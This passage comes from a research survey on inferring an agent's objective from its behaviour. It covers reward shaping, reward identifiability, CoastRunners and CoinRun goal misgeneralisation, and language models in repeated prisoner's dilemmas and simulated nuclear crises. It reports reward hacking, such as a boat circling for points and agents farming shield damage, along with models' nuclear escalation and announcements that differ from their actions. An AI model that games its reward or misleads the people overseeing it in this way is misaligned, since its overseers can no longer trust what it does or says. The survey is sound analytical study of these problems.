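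Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change except rescaling may alter which play is optimal in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore safely make only these changes. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that don't cancel.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal its reward either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of each action's value. Under a broad class of action-selection rules, the two learners behave identically throughout training. An observer could therefore mistake a difference in initial value estimates for a difference in reward.

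A short-sighted player can play differently under the two rewards. In the three-state example, a player who looks only one step ahead ends the game at once under the original reward, because 1 is more than 0, but captures under the shaped one, because 6 is more than −2. The observer has to know how far ahead the player looks to use this difference to tell the rewards apart.

### The player who always errs

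Shaping makes a reward look different without changing what a competent player tries to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, in which the same play can fit both an aim and its exact opposite.

One model splits a player's behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that takes a reward and returns a way of playing. The planner contains all the player's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the resulting play, and any reward can explain that play with a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores its reward and always returns the play in question.

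A less trivial planner lets the opposite reward explain the same play. Let p be a planner that chooses good moves, and let −p be the planner that does, for any reward, what p would do for the negative of that reward. Then −p with the reward −R plays exactly like p with the reward R. On this account, AlphaGo wanted to lose to Lee Sedol but always chose the worst moves for doing so. Testing it with a new position, komi or opponent wouldn't rule this out, because −p reverses its reward in every situation. The exact solver that caught KataGo's endgame mistakes wouldn't help either, because a losing move is a mistake only if the player wants to win.

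The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to act on the player's behalf. This helper's regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the record of play.

The explanation that an agent wants to lose and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to win and succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward, and reversing the signs of both adds very little to that program.

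Some empty explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. A planner and a reward together determine the play, so their description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the play. But a few extra instructions can turn a description of the play into an empty explanation. One such explanation pairs a reward of zero with a planner that makes the same moves whatever its reward. Another pairs a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever move the agent makes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

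The length of a program also depends on the programming language, as they acknowledge. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

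A game program's code and training record supply much of the information about its reward that its play leaves out. For example, a training run that made AlphaGo win more and more often is hard to reconcile with a reward for losing. A program that stores its opponent's chance of winning and picks the move with the lowest number plays just like one that stores its own chance and picks the highest, so an opposite aim during move selection can be just a difference in bookkeeping. The theorem is a bigger problem for inferring the rewards of people, or of programs whose origin nobody knows.

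### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who makes an assumption about how the player errs can narrow down the possible rewards much further. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data, even with unlimited amounts of it.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
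|---|---|
| Perfect play that shows every best move | Any change that keeps the same best moves |
| Noisy play with a known β | Shaping, and shifts of reward between chance outcomes |
| Noisy choices between stretches of play | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy play is more informative than perfect play because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. If the reward for ending the game after the capture rose from 2 to 200, a noisy player would capture more reliably, while a perfect player would capture just as before. Shaping leaves even noisy play unchanged because it lowers the value of every move in a position by the same amount.

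In the third row, a judge who knows the reward repeatedly says which of two stretches of play is better. These comparisons determine the reward almost completely, but only if the judge's errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Skalse and colleagues caution that real people rarely fit either this model or the model of perfect play.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for computing optimal play in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they show which result is better but not by how much, and a player facing chance events needs to know both. Someone who wants to know what the builders rewarded needs to rule out more rewards, because shaped and unshaped rewards are different answers to that question.

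Using a recovered reward in a changed environment is much less safe. Suppose a move leads to one of two positions with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 0 in both cases, while another gives 5 for the first position and −5 for the second. Both average zero, so even a noisy player treats the move the same way under either. If the wind then changes and makes the first position 60% likely, the second candidate's average becomes 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, while the first's stays at 0. With larger or smaller numbers in place of 5 and −5, the new average could take any value.

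Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for rewards that depend on the resulting position. Wherever the probabilities have changed, the old data do not limit a move's average reward. In a game, the opponent's replies help determine which position follows a move, so replacing the opponent can have the same effect as changing the wind.

### Adding a second player

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that one stable pattern of play reveals little about the players' rewards when each reward depends on what both players do. In their example, the stag hunt, two players simultaneously choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and hunting a hare. Suppose an observer sees both choose the stag every time and assumes that they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their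 own choice. The observer learns only that each player does at least as well with the stag as with the hare *while the other hunts the stag*.

All three of the following games, which are the same for both players, fit that observation. The table gives one player's reward.

| Choices | Stag hunt | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| This player stag, the other hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
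| This player hare, the other stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

If a player's partner switches to hares, the player should switch too in the real stag hunt but stay with the stag in both alternatives. The observer therefore can't tell whether the players need to coordinate, and can't predict how one would respond if the other switched.

Noise also helps here. In one version of the stag hunt, the two players err at different known rates and choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. Each percentage gives one equation for how much more the stag is worth than the hare, averaged over the other player's choices. The rewards are the same for both players, so the two equations can be solved together. The stag is better by about 3 when the other player hunts the stag, and the hare is better by about 1 when the other player hunts hares. This rules out both alternatives but doesn't give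 the four rewards themselves.

Without such symmetry, noisy play against one opponent determines only the average reward of each action over that opponent's choices. Freihaut and Ramponi found an exception in zero-sum games where the reward is the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. In these games, an observer can recover each part up to a constant. Few board games are likely to fit this description, because the value of an attack depends on how the opponent defends.

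### Rangers and poachers

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies an observer who has to act on the rewards they infer. For example, rangers want to plan patrols in a wildlife reserve without knowing what the poachers value. The poachers respond to the patrols, so a small error in estimating their reward can lead the rangers to a very bad plan.

The rangers are the *leader*, who commits to a policy μ, a set of probabilities for the possible patrols. The poacher is the *follower*, who responds to that policy with Boltzmann noise:

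P(poacher's action b) ∝ exp(η × average over patrols a of r(a, b))

Here r is the poacher's reward and η corresponds to β. Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching the poacher's response to one fixed policy can be useless for planning, however long the rangers watch. Their proof goes as follows, with invented numbers.

Rangers patrol the river on a share q of days and the hills on the rest. The poacher hunts either at the edge of the reserve, where he does little harm, or in its core. One possible poacher chooses the edge with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4(q − 0.5))), so he hunts there more often as river patrols increase. Another possible poacher hunts in the core more often as river patrols increase.

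| Share of days at the river | First poacher at the edge | Second poacher at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 88% | 12% |

If the rangers have always split their days evenly, both poachers would have left the same record. Rangers who knew which one they faced could keep him at the edge 88% of the time. If they don't know, the two poachers' percentages add up to 100 under any schedule they choose, so the shortfalls from 88% add up to 76 percentage points. Against at least one of the poachers, the rangers therefore do at least 38 points worse than they could have.

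This is a worst case. Bergerault and colleagues can construct such a pair of poachers for any fixed schedule, but the pair depends on the schedule. If these rangers had patrolled the river on 60% of days, the first poacher would have chosen the edge about 60% of the time and the second about 40%, and we could have told them apart from a long enough record.

The example also explains the criterion that Bergerault and colleagues propose. They don't ask how close the estimated reward is to the true one. They ask what the leader loses by planning with the estimate:

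loss = J(best policy) − J(policy chosen from the estimate)

J is the leader's average reward after the follower has responded to the policy. Errors that would never change the leader's plan do not add to the loss. Measuring the loss against a fixed opponent would miss the main danger, that the poacher moves in response to the patrols.

Their method chooses patrols partly to learn from the poacher's response. It assumes that the poacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in most inverse reinforcement learning, and that η is known.

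1. Try a planned spread of patrols to get a rough first estimate of the weights.
2. Find the weights that make all the responses so far most probable.
3. Choose the next patrol policy to be as informative as possible about the weights that are still uncertain.
4. Record the poacher's response and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses the Fisher information, which measures how well a response distinguishes nearby weights. For a policy μ, it equals η² times the covariance of the patrol-averaged features across the poacher's likely actions. If all of those actions have the same features under a policy, the poacher's choice between them doesn't depend on the weights, so observing that choice gives no information about the weights.

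Bergerault and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K chosen interactions, so quadrupling K halves the loss. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. The guarantee requires a first stage whose length grows exponentially with η and with the bound on the size of the weights, although they say the method can run with a shorter first stage.

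Over 50 runs of a simulated anti-poaching task, the active method on average roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that learned from an equilibrium other methods had computed in advance. In a further comparison, both the active method and the runner-up learned from 1,600 poacher actions, and the rangers then used the estimates for several new patrol goals.

The runner-up was one of the methods that watched a fixed equilibrium. It did better than trying patrols at random, so passive observation was useful on this task, even though the theorem shows that it can be useless. Choosing informative patrols mattered more than merely varying them. The simulated poachers behaved as the method assumes, so the experiment is weak evidence about real poachers, who might make different mistakes or deliberately mislead the rangers. The theory covers repeated games in which each side makes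 a single choice per round. Extending it to games played over many moves, such as Go and chess, remains an open problem.

Other researchers try to recover the whole set of rewards that fit the record. According to Bergerault and colleagues' summary, Barbara and colleagues derive how many samples this takes when the observer watches a fixed expert, in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026). They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the nearest reward in the other. A perfect estimate would still include both poachers' rewards from the example above, and the rangers would still have to choose a schedule.

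### Changing the game, the opponent or the rules

Observing the same player in several environments removes some of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that optimal play determines the reward, except for its scale and an added constant, if it is observed in environments covering every possible way that actions lead to outcomes. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also changed how actions lead to outcomes so that they could identify the reward exactly from expert behaviour.

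These results depend on which inputs the reward can use. If it can depend on the position a move leads to, shaping leaves the best play unchanged in every environment with the same discount. But an observer can sometimes prevent the shaping terms from cancelling by interrupting the game. Suppose the player in the three-state example knows that, after a capture, someone will abandon the game 60% of the time before the final step. Under the original reward, capturing first is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.72, so the player should end the game at once for 1. Under the shaped reward, capturing first is worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.12 and ending at once is worth −2, so the player should capture first, because it usually keeps the 6 points without the later deduction. The test fails if the builders also apply that deduction when a game is abandoned.

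Watching a player face different opponents can narrow down its reward, because each opponent's mix of actions averages the payoffs differently. In the stag hunt, suppose a player with known noise faces one partner who hunts the stag 90% of the time and another who does so half the time. The player's choices against them give two equations, enough to work out how much better hunting the stag is than hunting the hare for each of the partner's actions. In general, the observer needs one opponent for each action an opponent can take, and their play must differ enough. Even then, the observer can't recover any part of the reward that depends only on the opponent's action, because the player can't influence it.

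This works only if the player has information about its opponent. With its handicap setting off, KataGo would reach different positions against a weaker opponent, but its choice in any given position wouldn't change. To vary the opponent for such a program, the observer has to change the setting that describes the opponent.

An observer who controls the game can choose the test that reveals the most about the agent's objective. For a Go program, the observer could search thousands of positions, at several values of komi, for those where the candidate objectives recommend different moves.

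## CoastRunners and CoinRun: intended goal, reward and learned goal

Changing a level in a video game can help distinguish between candidate objectives, as changing komi can in Go. In 2021, researchers moved the coin in a simple platform game called CoinRun, and an agent that had been rewarded only for reaching the coin ran past it. Five years earlier, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners had also failed to do what its builders intended, but there the problem was the reward. Inferring the training objective from play would have worked for CoastRunners but not for CoinRun.

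### The boat that did not race

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that players with high scores would also finish the race, so it used the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

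The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI says that the agent could not have scored as much by completing the course normally.

A spectator could have inferred from the boat's circling that the reward was for hitting targets. They would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI wanted the boat to circle, but more watching would not correct the mistake, because OpenAI's intention was never part of the training. A spectator who assumed that everyone was playing for points would also misjudge the human players as simply worse at hitting targets, when they were probably trying to win the race.

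DeepMind (2020) described the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best way to play. A potential-based bonus could not have changed it, because such a bonus cancels out no matter how long the boat circles.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, stress that the course mattered as well as the reward. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. The same reward might then have produced ordinary racing, and a spectator could not have distinguished that reward from one for finishing. They also describe StarCraft II agents that let enemy units regrow their shields, because the agents were rewarded for damage and could damage a restored shield again.

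An exploit doesn't even have to earn more reward than the intended play. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a small gridworld boat race in which the agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. An agent racing around the track therefore gains 2 points on each arrow tile and loses 1 on each tile in between. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile gives the same sequence of rewards. Agents trained on this reward find the exploit by themselves, but it would be wrong to infer that the exploit earns more than racing.

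OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations or feedback, or infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. A more recent paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), proposes training an agent against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. This could have helped in CoastRunners only if the set included rewards under which circling scores badly.

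### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and competently navigated to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than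 the training objective.

In the training levels, an agent trying to get the coin would make the same moves as one trying to go right, so watching more of these levels doesn't change the odds between the two goals. Moving the coin creates positions where the two goals lead to different moves, and the agent's play in those positions favours "go right", even though the reward was for getting the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can have this result.

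The observer could avoid the mistake by checking where the coin was during training. If it was always at the right-hand end, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have trained much the same agent, so its habit of running right is almost no evidence about which reward the builders used.

### How often did it ignore the coin?

A character that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

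In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and compared the agent with a crude player that chose randomly among three rightward moves. They also tested ACE, their proprietary method.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing two candidate rewards at once | 65.42% |
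| ACE, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.70% |

The trained agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, hardly better than the crude player's 44.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they saw it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

That one scene is better evidence than the result of any single level, because a competent coin-seeker would hardly ever stand jumping at a wall with a reachable coin behind it. If a coin-seeker succeeds as often as the best ACE agent and a right-goer as often as the crude player, collecting a coin multiplies the odds that the agent is a coin-seeker by only 1.3, and missing one multiplies the odds that it is a right-goer by about 1.6.

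ACE explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward, then produced two candidate rewards that both fitted the training levels, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each. This is attractive because the program itself finds cases where the two rewards differ, but the results come from one game and outsiders can't inspect the algorithm.

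### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test if it had been placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. Placing it at random in a larger share of levels strengthened the effect.

The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built gridworld mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). In one maze, under ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner where the cheese usually was until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to make the mouse follow the cheese instead of the dish.

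Their explanation is that training is never perfect. If only 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 1% of the maximum reward. Training that stops within 1% of the maximum reward can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues tried three other games, each with a different kind of ambiguity.

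| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

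The researchers also trained agents in the cheese maze with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on position until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide to the reward.

Choosing the gem is not clearly a mistake. "Yellow thing" and "diagonal line" described the rewarded object equally well, and an observer cannot tell from the reward which one the builders meant. The observer also cannot assume that agents generally follow colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its mazes.

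In the third game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys became plentiful, half of them were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. An observer would naturally infer that the agent had been rewarded for collecting keys, but keys had only been a means of getting the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that useless keys also influence language models in gridworlds, perhaps because the models associate keys with progress in games.

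Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report a milder version in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their game has apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters. They trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples, although shields had never earned it a reward. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

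### Is "go right" a goal or a habit?

Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs that task well in the situation, whether or not it represents the goal internally. "Go right" easily qualifies as such a goal. But a stricter observer might ask whether the agent is trying to get somewhere or just tends to move right.

*Place vs. Response Learning* describes how psychologists test for this in rats. They teach a rat to run a maze for food, then pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. They call the behaviour goal-directed if the rat stops running the maze and a habit if it continues. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions look like habits when the procedure doesn't reduce the food's value enough.

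This problem is extreme in CoinRun because the agent has stopped learning by the time of the test, so it can't find out that the right-hand end has lost its value. It would keep running right in either case.

A more informative test would use levels where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long walk to the left. An agent that just has a habit of moving right should get stuck, while one that aims for the end should go left. Either agent would need practice with such detours during training, with the coin still at the end. Otherwise, failure might only show that it had never learned to walk left.

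Langosco and colleagues ruled out the end wall as the agent's goal. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those values. The part that chose the moves and the part that evaluated positions had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to attribute a single learned goal to the agent.

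They also proposed a formal test, which compares how probable a path is for a goal-seeking agent and for a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a gridworld, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for paths to the goal's old position, and 7% for paths that wandered until they met a memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so the test doesn't settle the question about CoinRun.

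Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of Langosco's maze agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5×5 area at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice was not just random.

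The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers had picked, though not every spot worked.

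A fixed habit of moving up and right would have no target that one could move like this. But the channels track the cheese, not the corner, so the agent could have both a goal of reaching the cheese and a habit of heading for the corner. In CoinRun, the corresponding experiment would be to look for activity that tracks the end of the level, shift it to the left, and see whether the agent turns around.

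### Predicting and preventing the mismatch

Brown and Young asked whether an agent's training history could predict what it would pursue in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice of two objects in 276 test environments. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This consistency makes it more reasonable to say the agents learned goals, although a reflex to approach crosses, for example, would also be consistent.

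Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An observer who correctly inferred an agent's preferences could therefore recover an objective that its builders had since replaced. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training tasks. Builders could use it to decide where to test.

Another approach is to train a policy people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree on a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and obstacles moved confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, so this looks more like a loss of skill than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

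Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent the mismatch by having a second program choose training levels with high regret, where the agent earns far less than the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese has moved, so it gets more practice on the levels that separate the two goals. They prove that an agent trained to keep its worst-case regret close to the minimum will pursue the true goal nearly as well as possible in any mix of the available levels.

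In the experiments, the best version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it needed to know the highest possible reward in each level. When the program had to estimate that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key-and-chest game. High scores in that game are hard to reach by chance when chests are rare, so the program underestimated what a good agent could earn.

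The method also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, as it was in CoinRun. It would not have fixed CoastRunners, where the circling boat scored more than any normal run of the course. The boat's regret was therefore low, and searching for high-regret courses would have trained it to find lagoons more reliably.

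## Language models playing games

The CoinRun agent's play could mislead an observer even though the agent learned from a single reward. It is harder still to infer a language model's training objective from its play, because winning games was at most a small part of its training. When a language model bluffs at poker or launches a missile in a simulated crisis, an observer can't assume that its builders rewarded bluffing, launching or even winning. Researchers have nevertheless described these models in terms such as "ruthless" or "forgiving". Each description is a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to change the game and see whether the model still fits it.

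### What can shape a move

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection that includes chess records, poker advice and decades of writing on nuclear strategy. It may therefore choose a move because similar texts usually continue that way. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions a likely example, GPT-3.5-turbo, which could play chess from the standard notation for game records but apparently relied on memorised patterns.

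Developers then train the model further. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. A considerate manner learned this way might carry over into a game. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, which can include games. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on rewards based on Stockfish's analysis of its chess moves. One could infer that model's training objective from its play somewhat as one could with AlphaGo, but it is an exception among language models.

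The prompt can override much of this. *SAGE* (2026) uses prompts to create opponents for Leduc Hold'em, a tiny version of poker. Under the "nit" prompt, the model must play only kings and fold everything else, while under the "maniac" prompt it must bet or raise with any hand. An observer who saw the nit fold a queen would be learning about the prompt rather than the model's training objective.

The prompt usually also states the game's payoffs. AlphaGo's search calculated which move had the best chance of winning, but a language model has no built-in step that maximises the payoffs in its prompt. Its moves are evidence of a learned goal, though perhaps only of the goal it pursues under that prompt.

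### Cooperating when the game may end

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of repeated games. Models from OpenAI and Google played against each other and against fixed strategies such as Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. A model from Anthropic joined the last tournament. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The language models made 31,949 moves, giving a short written reason for each. The prompt told them to maximise their total score and stated the chance that the match would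 end after each round.

That chance, p, determines what a score-maximiser should do. Against Grim Trigger, the expected totals are

always cooperating: 3/p

always defecting: 5 + (1 − p)/p

Cooperating earns more than defecting when p, the chance of the game ending, is below 50%. When p is 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. When p is 75%, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.3, so a score-maximiser should defect.

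| Chance of ending | Models | Google model cooperated | OpenAI model cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash played as a score-maximiser should and ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. It was clearly not a competent score-maximiser. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may have failed to work out what the odds implied. In one of its written reasons, it mentioned the 75% chance and then recommended cooperating because this could "foster trust".

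Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Google's models as ruthless and OpenAI's as cooperative. Google's models cooperated less than OpenAI's in every tournament, but the size of the gap varied. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, the gap was 18 percentage points between the older models and 2 between the newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as often as GPT-4o mini and much more often than its predecessor.

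Forgiveness also depended on the opponents. When an opponent had just defected against its cooperation, GPT-4o mini cooperated again 15.5% of the time in the ordinary 10% tournament, but 47.3% of the time in the last tournament, where most opponents were language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 3.4% to 9.1%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving at 62.6%. The two models that played in both tournaments kept the same ranking, but an estimate of GPT-4o mini's forgiveness based on the first would have been far too low for the second.

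Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The thousands of moves within a tournament are not independent, because early results determine which opponents remain.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with all-out conventional war at 100 and the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

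Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

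GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. An observer who had seen only the games without a deadline might have called the model a pacifist. Its moves fit a player that tries to win but is averse to escalation, and so waits while it still has time to recover. The moves don't show where this aversion came from. Payne suggests that preference training taught it, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome it, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

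The two groups of games also differed in their scenarios, not just in whether they had a deadline, and some of Payne's deadline scenarios encouraged a nuclear attack. According to one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and another included the words "all options must be considered". The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a contest over mineral rights, in which neither country's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there, and won both, but the scenario also emphasized that the winner would take everything.

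The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, so escalating was a way to win. It therefore doesn't show that a model is aggressive, just as sacrificing a pawn doesn't show that AlphaZero is reckless. None of the three models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which would be surprising in a real crisis but is less so in a game scored this way.

The prompt also assigned each side a leader. It described Premier Beta as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, which Payne calls "the madman", wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used intentionally. In a game between two copies of Claude, the one playing Beta also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation". Payne reports that the differences between models persisted when they switched sides, so the assigned leaders can't explain all of those differences.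 But what the models wrote about their own style or reputation is poor evidence of their character, because it repeats the prompt.

Claude's apparent deception should be interpreted with similar caution. At low levels, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the middle and upper ranges its actions exceeded them 60% to 70% of the time. According to Payne's detailed description, players saw each other's announcements only after both had moved, so a false announcement could affect an opponent's later expectations but couldn't mislead it about the current turn.

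The game also raised some nuclear-level actions to a higher level by accident. GPT-5.2 twice reached full-scale nuclear war this way after choosing a lower level. In one of these cases it had announced exactly the level it chose, so anyone comparing the announcement with the recorded action would have wrongly concluded that it had lied.

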